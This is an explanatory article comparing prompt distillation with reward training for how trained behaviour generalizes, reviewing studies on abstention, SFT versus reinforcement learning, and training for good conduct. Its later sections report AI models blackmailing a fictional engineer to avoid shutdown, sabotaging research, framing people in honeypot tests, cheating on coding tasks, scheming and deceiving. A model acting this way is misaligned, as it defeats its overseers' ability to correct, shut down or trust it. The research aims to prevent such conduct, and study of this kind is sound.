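# Does behaviour distilled from a prompt generalize like behaviour learned from reward?

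## How a prompt is distilled and how reward shapes a model

Prompt distillation and reinforcement learning are two ways of training a behaviour into a language model. In prompt distillation, also called context distillation, developers write instructions that produce the behaviour, then train the model to behave the same way without them. In reinforcement learning, or reward training, they score answers the model produces and train it to make high-scoring ones more likely. Both methods store the behaviour in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so nobody has to ask for it in a prompt. Few experiments have compared the two methods side by side to test whether the behaviour generalizes equally well.

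Researchers have trained models to admit uncertainty both by distilling a prompt and by using reward. *Behavioral Traits as Privileged Supervision for Self-Distilled Reasoning* (2026) starts from a short written instruction to answer honestly, check uncertain steps, "avoid fabricating facts or unsupported conclusions" and correct overconfident claims. One copy of the model, the prompted teacher, receives this instruction. Another copy, the student, does not, and training moves its word-by-word probabilities towards the teacher's. The training questions were mathematics problems, but Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, also became better at declining questions that lack a fact needed to answer them. Its F1 rose from 55.0 to 63.0, on a scale of 100 that rewards declining unanswerable questions and penalises declining the others.

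*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained the behaviour with a reward instead. The model earned +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an answer that amounted to "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong one. On CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model given retrieved documents answered 43.5% of questions wrongly before training and 19.4% after it. Correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, so the drop in wrong answers did not come only from saying "I don't know" more often.

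These results do not show which method is better. Wei and colleagues tested only reward training. *Behavioral Traits* tested both methods, and its reward-trained Qwen3-8B scored 59.8, slightly below the distilled one. But that reward was for correct mathematics, not for admitting ignorance. The distilled model did not learn from the prompt alone either, because the training weighted the teacher's guidance by whether the student's final answer was right. Without that weighting, the smallest model's average mathematics score fell from 55.9 to 52.3, compared with 51.3 for the same model with no training. Rewarding abstention does not always help either. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried four versions of reward training on Qwen3-14B, with no distillation arm, and found no consistent gains, though each run used only 504 questions.

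"Holding up" covers two properties, generalization and robustness. A trained behaviour generalizes if it also appears on inputs that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the training inputs in subject, format or task. It is robust if it persists when something works against it, such as a jailbreak (a prompt written to make a model do what it was trained to refuse), an instruction to do the opposite, or later training for another purpose. Even the original prompt can work against it, since a student's performance can fall when the prompt behind its training is put back, an effect called context-induced degradation. A behaviour can have one property without the other. For example, a model might learn to say "I don't know" on mathematics questions and do the same on law questions, but stop when a user insists on an answer.

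### What a prompt does to a model

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. To write an answer, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model therefore shows a behaviour with some probability. For example, it might refuse a certain request with probability 0.2 and comply the rest of the time.

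A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's message. It can be a single sentence or a whole constitution, which is a document stating how a model should behave and why. The prompt changes the model's predictions by adding to the text they depend on, so p(answer | question) becomes p(answer | prompt, question), while the weights stay the same. For example, a prompt might raise the probability of a refusal from 0.2 to 0.9, and removing the prompt would return it to 0.2.

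Training a model on the text of a prompt does not make the prompt's effect permanent. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) shows why with a toy example. If a model is given the numbers from 1 to 63 as a prompt, it predicts 64 next with near certainty. If it is trained on the list instead, it becomes more likely to produce similar text, but it does not start from 64 when it next runs. A developer who wants a model to follow an instruction needs to reproduce the effect of the prompt, because training on the instruction's text would teach the model to recite it.

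### Training on the teacher's answers

Thinking Machines' *Prompt Distillation*, a guide that the AI company publishes for users of its training service, gives the common recipe, with a prompt that asks for the language of a text as a two-letter code. Applied to admitting uncertainty, it runs as follows:

1. Collect a set of questions. They need no reference answers.
2. Put the instruction in front of each question and let the teacher answer.
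3. Delete the instruction, and keep each bare question with the answer it received.
4. Train the student on these pairs by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means raising the probability of each token of a fixed example answer, given the question and the tokens before it.

The student trains on hard questions paired with the reply "I don't know", but its input leaves out the prompt that led to the reply. It can fit many such pairs only by learning to reply this way without the prompt.

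Askell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021 and called it context distillation. Their prompt consisted of fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words, in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. They wanted to remove the prompt because it filled up the model's limited context and required extra computation on every use. Their method differed from the recipe above in that the training text came from a large existing corpus, and the student learned to match the probabilities that the prompted model assigned throughout that text. The distilled models produced about as little toxic text as the prompted ones. Human raters slightly preferred the prompted model, choosing it about 53% of the time.

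Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, turned this into a general method. Their teacher and student began as the same model and differed only in what each received and had to produce. The teacher's template contained detailed instructions and examples, while the student's contained little or nothing. A function removed the teacher's reasoning steps from its output, so the student had to learn to give the final answer directly. In one experiment, the student scored 9.0 on a measure of overlap with reference answers before distillation, when it had no way of telling which task to do, and 34.7 afterwards. The teacher, which had the instructions, scored 43.4. A student that copies its teacher perfectly will match the teacher's score, and Snell and colleagues treated that score as a ceiling in most of their experiments.

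Neither of these founding papers included a model trained with reward. The distillation method has changed little since. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) uses it to give models odd habits for interpretability research. It gives the teacher an instruction only while the teacher generates replies, then trains a student with a different architecture on those replies, paired with the prompts without the instruction.

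This training is off-policy because the text comes from something other than the student being trained. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, count even the student's own earlier answers as off-policy once further training has changed the student. The signal is dense, though, because the student learns from every token of every answer. How much it learns from each token depends on whether the developer keeps only the sampled token or also the probabilities the teacher computed for the alternatives. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) recommends training on the full set of probabilities, which the teacher can compute for a complete answer in a single pass. Training on sampled answers alone gives the same signal on average, but with more noise.

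### Measuring the gap between student and teacher

To match probabilities, one needs a number for how far apart two distributions are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum is over every possible outcome x. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Each term is weighted by P, so swapping P and Q can change the result.

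Suppose that a student refuses a request with probability 0.2 and the prompted teacher refuses it with probability 0.9. With only two outcomes, refusing and complying, the two directions are:

- KL(teacher, student) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.354 − 0.208 ≈ 1.15
- KL(student, teacher) = 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.1) = −0.301 + 1.664 ≈ 1.36

KL(teacher, student) is called forward KL, and KL(student, teacher) is called reverse KL. They are close here because neither model gives any outcome a probability near zero. They differ more when one model does. If the student's probability of refusing falls to 0.001 and the teacher's stays at 0.9, forward KL rises to 5.89 but reverse KL rises only to 2.29. If the student's probability is 0.2 and the teacher's is 0.999, forward KL is 1.60 and reverse KL is 5.03.

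Forward KL most heavily penalizes a student that almost never does what the teacher often does, while reverse KL most heavily penalizes a student that often does what the teacher almost never does. If the student can match the teacher exactly, the choice doesn't change the final target, because both reach zero at the same point. It matters when the student can't match the teacher. Song and Zheng illustrate this with a teacher distribution that has two separate peaks and a student that can form only one. Minimizing forward KL spreads the student across both peaks and the gap between them, while minimizing reverse KL concentrates it on one peak. If an honesty prompt leads a teacher to sometimes give a flat "I don't know" and sometimes a hedged best guess, a weak student trained with reverse KL might learn only one of those habits.

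Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers is equivalent to minimizing forward KL. Its loss, the cross-entropy, equals KL(teacher, student) plus the entropy of the teacher's distribution. That entropy is constant as long as the teacher does not change, so training can reduce only the divergence. In the refusal example, the cross-entropy is 1.471, of which 0.325 is the teacher's entropy and 1.146 is the divergence.

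### Training on the student's answers

A student trained only on its teacher's answers may, in use, make a mistake that the teacher never made, and then have to continue from text unlike anything in its training. On-policy training addresses this by training the student on text it has just produced. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines this method with a prompt that only the teacher sees. The student answers a question without the prompt. The teacher is then given the prompt, the question and the student's answer, and computes its next-token probabilities at each position in the answer without generating any text itself. The loss is the reverse KL between student and teacher at each position, averaged over the answer, and training updates the student's weights to reduce it.

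Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares ordinary off-policy distillation to watching a grandmaster, who plays excellent moves but in positions a beginner seldom reaches. It compares on-policy distillation to playing your own game while an engine grades each move from blunder to brilliant.

The mark for a token can be as simple as ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability). In the refusal example, with the decision treated as a single token, the student gets ln(0.1/0.8) = −2.08 if it complies, which makes complying less likely. It gets ln(0.9/0.2) = +1.50 if it refuses, which makes refusing more likely. The student complies 80% of the time, so its average mark is 0.8 × (−2.08) + 0.2 × 1.50 ≈ −1.36. This is the reverse KL from before with its sign changed, so raising the average mark is the same as lowering the divergence.

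The teacher's mark for each token depends on the tokens before it. Thinking Machines give the example of a student model answering a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treats the question as arithmetic and misses the point that ice melts. The teacher, a much larger model with no special prompt in this case, assigns low probability to the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning. It barely penalizes the wrong final answer, because that answer follows naturally from the arithmetic.

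Ye and colleagues compare the student with the teacher on the 256 tokens the student considers most likely at each position, rather than only on the token it produced. They keep the teacher frozen by default because training was less stable when the teacher changed along with the student. *Behavioral Traits* updates its teacher slowly to follow the student, and uses a symmetric divergence instead of forward or reverse KL. Ye and colleagues compared their method with off-policy distillation and with leaving the prompt in place, but not with training on reward. Their results bear on whether a model should train on its own outputs.

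### Training on a score

Reward training also uses the student's own answers, but it relies on scores for those answers rather than a teacher's probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes two main sources of scores. For matters of taste and conduct, developers collect human preferences between answers and train a separate reward model to predict them. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics, that program can provide the score.

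The most common algorithm in the experiments that bear on prompt distillation is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods trained a second large model to estimate how good a score to expect at each point. GRPO does without it and compares answers to the same question with one another:

1. The student produces a group of answers to one question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
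2. A reward model or a checking program gives each answer a score.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The update makes the tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.
5. A limit called clipping stops any one update from going too far. If the limit is 20%, a token with a positive advantage earns nothing more once its probability has risen by a fifth.

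Suppose a model answers a question four times under the scoring of Wei and colleagues, giving two correct answers, one "I don't know" and one error. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and −1, the average is 0.25, and the "I don't know" gets an advantage of −0.30. On a harder question, the model gives one "I don't know" and three errors. The average is then −0.75, and the "I don't know" gets an advantage of +1.73. Training therefore discourages "I don't know" on questions the model can often answer and encourages it on questions the model cannot, without anyone having to label which questions are which.

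The result depends heavily on the scoring rule. Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Under that rule, if a group consists of one admission of ignorance and one error, both score −1, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The model soon almost stopped abstaining. On CRAG, with retrieved documents, 99.8% of its responses were either correct or wrong answers, compared with 76% under the three-way reward. Reward also can't teach a model to abstain if the model never says "I don't know" in any of its attempts, because there is no abstention to reinforce. A prompted teacher does not have this problem, provided that the prompt works.

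The numbers in a reward also determine how cautious a model should be. Terven and colleagues give 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is p − τ, so answering is better than abstaining only when p exceeds τ. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85. The scoring used by Wei and colleagues is equivalent to a threshold of one half. The written instruction in *Behavioral Traits* sets no threshold, so the model's caution depends on how it interprets words like "justify". *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state its confidence along with its answer, and the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right.

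Reward gives a sparser signal than distillation. An answer of several hundred tokens gets a single score, so training makes the good steps in a bad answer less likely along with the bad ones. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a version that scores each reasoning step, which gives a denser signal than a single score but a sparser one than distillation.

The original GRPO penalizes the student for drifting from the starting model, because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and training hard against it can produce answers that score well without being good. GRPO subtracts β · KL(student, starting model) from its objective, where β sets the strength of the penalty; *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. This is reverse KL again, so it most heavily penalizes answers the starting model would almost never have given. The penalty is optional, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which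 trains models to use tools in mathematics, leaves it out. In the multi-round version of GRPO, the current model becomes the new reference at the start of each round, so the penalty limits drift within a round but not the total drift across rounds.

### What changes from one method to another

Thinking Machines classifies training methods by what produces the text and how dense the signal is. A full comparison also includes the source of the target and the direction of the divergence. On-policy distillation and reward training can require very similar code. Thinking Machines turned a reward-training program into on-policy distillation by replacing the starting model with the teacher in the drift penalty, and under certain conditions the two objectives are the same.

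| | Off-policy prompt distillation | On-policy prompt distillation | Reward training with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the target | Prompted teacher | Prompted teacher | Reward model or checking program |
| Who writes the training text | Usually the teacher | The student | The student |
| Density of the signal | Every token | Every token | Usually one score per answer |
| Direction of the divergence | KL(teacher, student) | Usually KL(student, teacher) | KL(student, starting model), as an optional penalty |

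## The view that reward training generalizes further

Some researchers hold that a model learns how to produce good answers when it is trained on reward, but only what they look like when it copies examples. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on every token of an example, so the model learns the wording and layout along with the reasoning, whether or not they contributed to the result. A reward for the right result doesn't depend on the wording or the route taken, and a method that works on many questions receives more reward than a trick that works on a few. If this view is right, rewarded behaviour should keep working when surface features of a task, such as its wording, change, and copied behaviour should fail.

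In the OpenAI study *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote that reward training lets models "explore strategies, discover new behaviors, and internalize patterns that go beyond imitation". They also suggested that a few steps of SFT might bring out a persona only shallowly, while reward training might entrench it.

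*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument that trial and error teaches a robot to recover when it strays from its demonstrations. But that argument would apply to any training on the model's own attempts, with or without a reward.

### Cards and street directions

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence. It trained the same model with SFT and with reward, then changed the rules of the task. The experiment did not include a prompted teacher.

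In one task, a card game, the model sees four cards and must combine their values, using each once, to make 24. The prompt states what the face cards are worth. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, and at test time they counted as 11, 12 and 13. Suppose the hand is a king, a queen and two twos. Under the training rule, 10 + 10 + 2 + 2 makes 24. Under the test rule, the same sum makes 29, so the model needs a different expression, such as 13 + 12 − 2 ÷ 2.

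In the other task, the model followed written directions through real street scenes to a destination, choosing a move at each step. It trained with compass moves such as "northeast", then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left". Both tasks came in a text version and a version with images. In the image versions, Chu and colleagues also tested changes in appearance while keeping the rules the same. They trained the model on black suits and tested it on red ones, or trained it on routes in New York and tested it in other cities.

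Chu and colleagues first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some SFT so that it would answer in a usable format. They then gave one copy more SFT and trained another on reward with PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, using equal computation for each. In the reward arm, a checking program scored each attempt and returned a short text comment, and the model could then try again.

| Test condition (scores in %) | Shared starting model | After more SFT | After reward training |
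|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new face-card values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, new face-card values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation as text, new move names | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation with images, new move names | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images, new suit colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

In every row, reward training improved on the starting model and SFT made it worse. But when the rules changed, most of the gap came from SFT's losses. In text navigation, the starting model already picked the right move 80.8% of the time with the new names. Further SFT lowered that by 79.5 points, while reward training raised it by 11. The tests with new suits and new cities are better evidence that reward training teaches something transferable. In the new cities, it added 61 points and far exceeded the benchmark's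 previous best of 44.0%.

Chu and colleagues also found conditions under which reward training failed. Without prior SFT, no run on the card game improved, because the base model rambled and the checking program could find no answer to score. Reward training also failed when it started from a model with too much SFT, which kept applying the training rule even when the prompt stated a different one. The gains also depended on the number of retries. Reward training raised the score under the new card values by 5.99 points with ten rounds of feedback, but by only 0.48 with one. In the image version of the card game, the SFT arm did worse than reward training even under the training rule. Ten further runs with other settings did not fix this, so that row partly reflects a failure to learn the task.

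Results from robotics partly support this view. Liu and colleagues trained OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, to pick up an object and place it in a container. Reward training did much better than SFT when the starting positions changed or someone moved the object partway through, and moderately better with unfamiliar objects and instructions. The two methods were about equal with unfamiliar tables and textures, so the visual advantage that Chu and colleagues found did not appear. PPO worked, but GRPO had difficulty learning the task.

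### Better examples close most of the gap

The collapse under new rules has a simpler explanation than a general tendency of SFT to memorize. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rule in the prompt was the same in every training example. The rule therefore didn't help predict the answer, and the model could learn to ignore it.

They tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training prompts called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the test prompts used other names, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4. After SFT, both models solved more than 90% of the puzzles with the original move names but none with the new names.

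Lin and colleagues then built a "fake environment", which tells the model to use the new names but accepts only the old ones. Qwen solved 93% of the puzzles in it, compared with 98% in the original version. It could still play Sokoban, but it no longer followed the part of the prompt that named the moves. The same test on the card game gave the same result for Llama but not for Qwen, which could still follow the new card values to some extent.

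The remedy was to vary the prompts. For each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues picked four random words as names for the moves and declared them in the prompt, so the model had to read the declaration to get the answer right. This solved the renaming problem but did nothing for harder puzzles. For those, they added written reasoning to the examples. Qwen's scores show the effect of each change:

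| Training of Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban (% solved) | Original puzzles | Renamed moves, three versions | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, fixed prompt, answers only | 98 | 0, 0, 0 | 19 |
| SFT, varied prompts, answers only | 91 | 92, 89, 84 | 9 |
| SFT, fixed prompt, with reasoning | 100 | 73, 80, 22 | 28 |
| SFT, varied prompts, with reasoning | 100 | 97, 98, 100 | 40 |
| Reward training | 90 | 76, 69, 55 | 10 |

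This is a strong reply to the claim that SFT cannot follow a changed instruction, but a weaker comparison with reward training, because the Sokoban reward gave full marks only for the move that a search program had chosen. A model that found a different good move was scored as if it had failed, which removes the freedom that is supposed to make reward training generalize. The reward for the card game depended on whether the equation was correct, and the results there were closer. With face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, Qwen solved 89% of hands after the improved SFT and 80% after reward training. Llama did better with reward training in one condition, hands of five cards instead of four, where it solved 37% compared with 23% after the improved SFT. For every method, Lin and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best average on these same tests, so all the scores are somewhat inflated.

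The improved SFT also depended on reward training. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reward on each task, then used it to generate the reasoning in the examples. They drew sixteen answers to each question and discarded the wrong ones. The experiment therefore shows that a student can copy what a reward-trained model has learned and apply it to new rules, but not whether examples from another source would have worked as well.

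Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, directly varied the source and number of the examples. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other benchmarks, including science exams, planning problems and commonsense questions in Indonesian. The model averaged 33.8 on these benchmarks before training and 43.8 after training with reward.

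SFT on one correct answer per problem matched reward training on mathematics but transferred poorly to other benchmarks. Training on answers from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, gave an average of 34.9 on those benchmarks, barely higher than with no training. Answers from the reward-trained copy of Qwen2.5-7B gave 38.7, and a mixture with 70% of its answers from that copy gave 40.1.

Much of that early gap may reflect the format of the model's answers rather than its reasoning. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice benchmark with up to ten options per question, so guessing should score about 10%. The model trained on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1% on it and 0.8% on a variant, and these two benchmarks account for about 70% of its shortfall relative to reward training. Scores that far below chance suggest that the model was not giving its answers in the form the scoring program expected, which would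 fit Lin and colleagues' finding about ignored instructions.

The earlier comparison also gave reward training more data, since GRPO used eight answers per problem and SFT used only one. Hou and colleagues therefore built SFT datasets of about 138,000 answers, the same number that reward training had used, with the same proportion of wrong answers. SFT on the reward-trained model's answers then averaged 43.7, almost the same as reward training. A mixture with 10% of its answers from Qwen3-14B averaged 44.4. Hou and colleagues describe this as better than reward training, but a tie is the safer reading, because each average has a standard error of about 0.4 from the test questions alone and they did not repeat the training runs. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and reward training scored 42.5.

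The remaining gap was between reward training and SFT on the outside teacher's answers. Even with the full 138,000 answers, SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers alone averaged 36.7, seven points below reward training. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the gap was 2.8 points.

Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more training answers to the wider variety of methods they contain. They had another model label the mathematical method in each answer, such as a parity argument or a proof by contradiction, and grouped the labels into 138 kinds. A dataset with one answer per problem from the reward-trained model covered 101 kinds, one with eight per problem covered 132, and the answers produced during reward training covered 137. Training on new answers worked better than repeating a smaller dataset for the same amount of computation. When they removed answers that used rare methods, the resulting model used those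 methods less often on MMLU-Pro (455 times instead of 550) and reached a correct answer with them 40 times instead of 108.

They also prove a version of this for a very simple one-layer model. Each question has K correct answers, one for each method. SFT learns the methods in proportion to how often they appear in the examples. It generalizes to new questions if the method they need makes up at least 1/log K of the examples, and gets at most half of them right if the method makes up less than 1/K. Reward training ends up giving all K methods nearly equal probability, because every correct answer earns the same reward. But the proof assumes that training uses the expected reward over all answers, including those a real model might never try, which gives reward training an advantage it lacks in practice.

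### Whether this applies to prompt distillation

None of these experiments used prompt distillation. Its most common form uses the same training step, SFT on fixed answers, so any effects of that step should carry over. But most of the failures came from the content of the examples, and prompt distillation trains on different examples.

In the card game and Sokoban, the model went wrong by treating a written rule as if it never changed, but prompt distillation deliberately trains the student to act as if the instruction were always there. A student that expresses uncertainty whatever its input contains has learned what the developer wanted, at least until somebody has a good reason to ask for something else. A fixed prompt can still cause trouble if every training question arrives as a single short message with no system prompt, because the student may then show the behaviour only in conversations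 of that form. Lin and colleagues' remedy of varying whatever should not matter would apply here too.

The source of the answers also differs. The answer-only Sokoban examples came from a search program and contained no reasoning. A prompted teacher writes ordinary answers, with reasoning if the developer wants it, and is often the same model as the student. When it is, the setup resembles the more successful condition in Hou and colleagues' experiment, where the examples came from a model closely related to the student. But that model had learned new mathematics through reward, whereas a prompt only changes how a model uses what it has already learned. Distilling a prompt from a larger, unrelated model is closer to the condition that scored 36.7.

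On-policy distillation is further still from these experiments, because it has no fixed examples to memorize.

A program can check whether four numbers have been combined to make 24, so training on the card game rewards exactly the right behaviour. Because no program can check honesty or fairness as cleanly, the card game is a best case for reward training, and a separate test is needed to find out whether the advantage extends to conduct.

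### Rewarding good conduct

The OpenAI study provides the most extensive evidence on conduct, though only for reward training. Jagadeesh and colleagues asked whether rewarding good behaviour in some situations would improve behaviour in others. Researchers already knew that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated settings, an effect called emergent misalignment.

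Across 13 OpenAI models and 33 alignment tests, models that did well on one test tended to do slightly better on others, which gave some reason to expect good behaviour to spread in a similar way. The average rank correlation was only 0.107, but randomly shuffling the scores gave values between −0.019 and 0.029 in 95% of cases. A shared tendency towards good conduct could produce this pattern, though the correlation is weak enough that many of the behaviours may be largely unrelated.

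For training, they wrote descriptions of fifteen beneficial traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about risks. A language model combined each description with one of twelve domains, such as health, law or engineering, to create conversations in which good behaviour takes some judgement. In one, a user writing about turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease asks whether a clinical trial the assistant had cited is real. In another, a company director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes, which would mean updating their firmware while they are working. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer, which for the turmeric question included retracting the unverifiable claim and not inventing citations.

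These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and OpenAI's standard reward-training data made up the other 95%. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computation, but trained only on the standard data. On new conversations about seven of the traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 on average, and the baseline scored 0.406.

The main test was a set of 53 other evaluations, on topics including deception, cheating on coding tasks, harmful requests and health advice. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. For example, the model was less deceptive when using software tools, although the added conversations did not train good conduct with tools.

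Two further runs tested whether the effect extended to subjects missing from the added data. The first excluded all health and science conversations, and the model still improved on health and mental-health evaluations, including some with marking criteria written by physicians. The second used only health conversations. On other subjects, the model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, 14 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on one.

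The largest gain Jagadeesh and colleagues single out from the health-only run was in coding. On tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The score for avoiding deception in the model's written reasoning rose less, from 0.595 to 0.663, and a small improvement on a general test of misalignment could have been chance. In a post on OpenAI's research blog, they add that the spread from health to other subjects initially surprised them and partly inspired the study.

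The result depended on what the reward favoured. The trait reward improved seven of ten representative evaluations, while another model, trained on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness and instruction following, did not improve significantly on any of them. Practising on difficult conversations was therefore not enough. But every model in the study was trained with some kind of reward. There was no distillation arm, in which a student would learn from the answers that a teacher with the trait descriptions in its prompt gave in the same conversations. The study therefore can't show that reward was necessary, or that it worked better than distillation would have.

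Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared answers only on questions that neither model refused, and scores were still higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110. But seven of those 20 tested the trained traits themselves. The average gain was about 0.20 on those seven and about 0.06 on the other thirteen. On a test of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, the gain was 0.002, so nearly all of the improvement on that test seems to have come from refusals.

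The gains were also smaller on realistic inputs. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used real conversations with OpenAI's products. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, but by an average of 3.6 points, which implies an average gain of roughly 11.5 points on the other 37 evaluations. The model might behave better when a prompt looks like a test, and Jagadeesh and colleagues do not rule this out. The trait-trained model also scored 7.1 points higher on a software engineering benchmark. This is reassuring about side effects, but the two models may therefore differ in general ability as well as conduct.

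### Hostile prompts and harmful training

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the good behaviour was robust by placing a description of a character at the start of the conversation. One character gave inaccurate and overconfident medical advice, another gave mental-health responses that OpenAI's rules forbid, and a third gave careful medical advice. The scores below are averages over five health and mental-health evaluations.

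| Character in the prompt | Compute-matched baseline | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Bad medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Forbidden mental-health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The bad medical adviser prompt lowered the baseline's score by 0.251 and the trait-trained model's by 0.119. The forbidden mental-health character lowered them by 0.211 and 0.032. In both cases, the difference between the models was larger than chance would easily explain. The careful adviser raised both models' scores by about the same amount, so the trait-trained model had not simply become less responsive to prompts.

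The baseline had also gone through reward training, so this result is good evidence that rewarding the traits made the difference. But it covers a narrow range of attacks. The characters were plain descriptions, not refined by trial and error as attackers refine jailbreaks, and all five evaluations concerned health, one of the domains in the training data.

For the last test, the researchers fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice and measured how far their scores fell. This time they compared the trait-trained model with one that had received no reward training.

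| Evaluation | Fall without reward training | Fall after trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Fine-tuning made both models give worse medical advice, as intended, but the damage spread much less in the trait-trained model. On the three evaluations outside health, its scores fell by an average of 0.10, compared with 0.36 for the other model.

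The cause is unclear, because the model that had learned the beneficial traits had also been through a large amount of ordinary reward training that the other had not. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any extensive reward training might make existing behaviour harder to change. Fine-tuning the compute-matched baseline on the same bad advice would have separated the two explanations. The result fits their suggestion that reward training entrenches a persona which SFT brings out only shallowly, but they did not test a model that had learned the same traits through SFT.

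## The view that a distilled prompt can teach principles

Other researchers think generalization depends more on what the training text explains than on whether the model copied an answer or earned a reward for it. A reward score measures only how good an answer was, whereas a developer can write reasons into a prompt. A teacher given that prompt tends to repeat the reasons in its answers, and a student trained on those answers learns the reasons along with the conduct. A model that has learned why an action is wrong may then avoid other actions that are wrong for the same reason, including ones nobody thought to train on.

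Suppose a model being trained with GRPO has a chance to sabotage a rival system, and a checking program gives 1 for leaving the rival alone and 0 for sabotage. In a group of eight attempts, seven leave the rival alone. The average score is 0.875, and each of the seven gets an advantage of +0.38, whether it explained why sabotage would be wrong, worried about getting caught or never noticed the opportunity. If all eight leave the rival alone, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from the question. A student that copies a prompted teacher can keep learning at that point, because its reasoning may still differ from the teacher's even though its actions match.

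Supporters also see a safety benefit in the prompt itself. Reward training changes billions of numbers that nobody can read, but a prompt describes the intended change in words, so people can inspect and edit it before it reaches the weights.

### The same actions with different reasons

The main evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In earlier tests, models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to prevent their own shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop this. They measured misconduct with three honeypots, which are test scenarios where a model can gain something by misbehaving. The model could blackmail someone in one, sabotage research in another and frame a person for a crime in the third. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

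Researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the test and respond to them. A language model then removed every response in which it judged that the assistant had given in to the temptation to misbehave. Supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts reduced the misconduct rate only to 15%, even though every example showed good conduct in a situation much like the test.

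They then generated Claude's responses with an added instruction in the system prompt, filtered them in the same way, and deleted the instruction before training. This is off-policy prompt distillation with a filter. They tried separate instructions about honesty, transparency, deference to humans and other themes, but the best one combined several of these. It told Claude to acknowledge uncertainty, to oppose deception, and to argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. Training on these transcripts reduced misconduct to about 3%. The results were similar when they repeated some of the measurements with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset, so the amount of data does not explain the gap.

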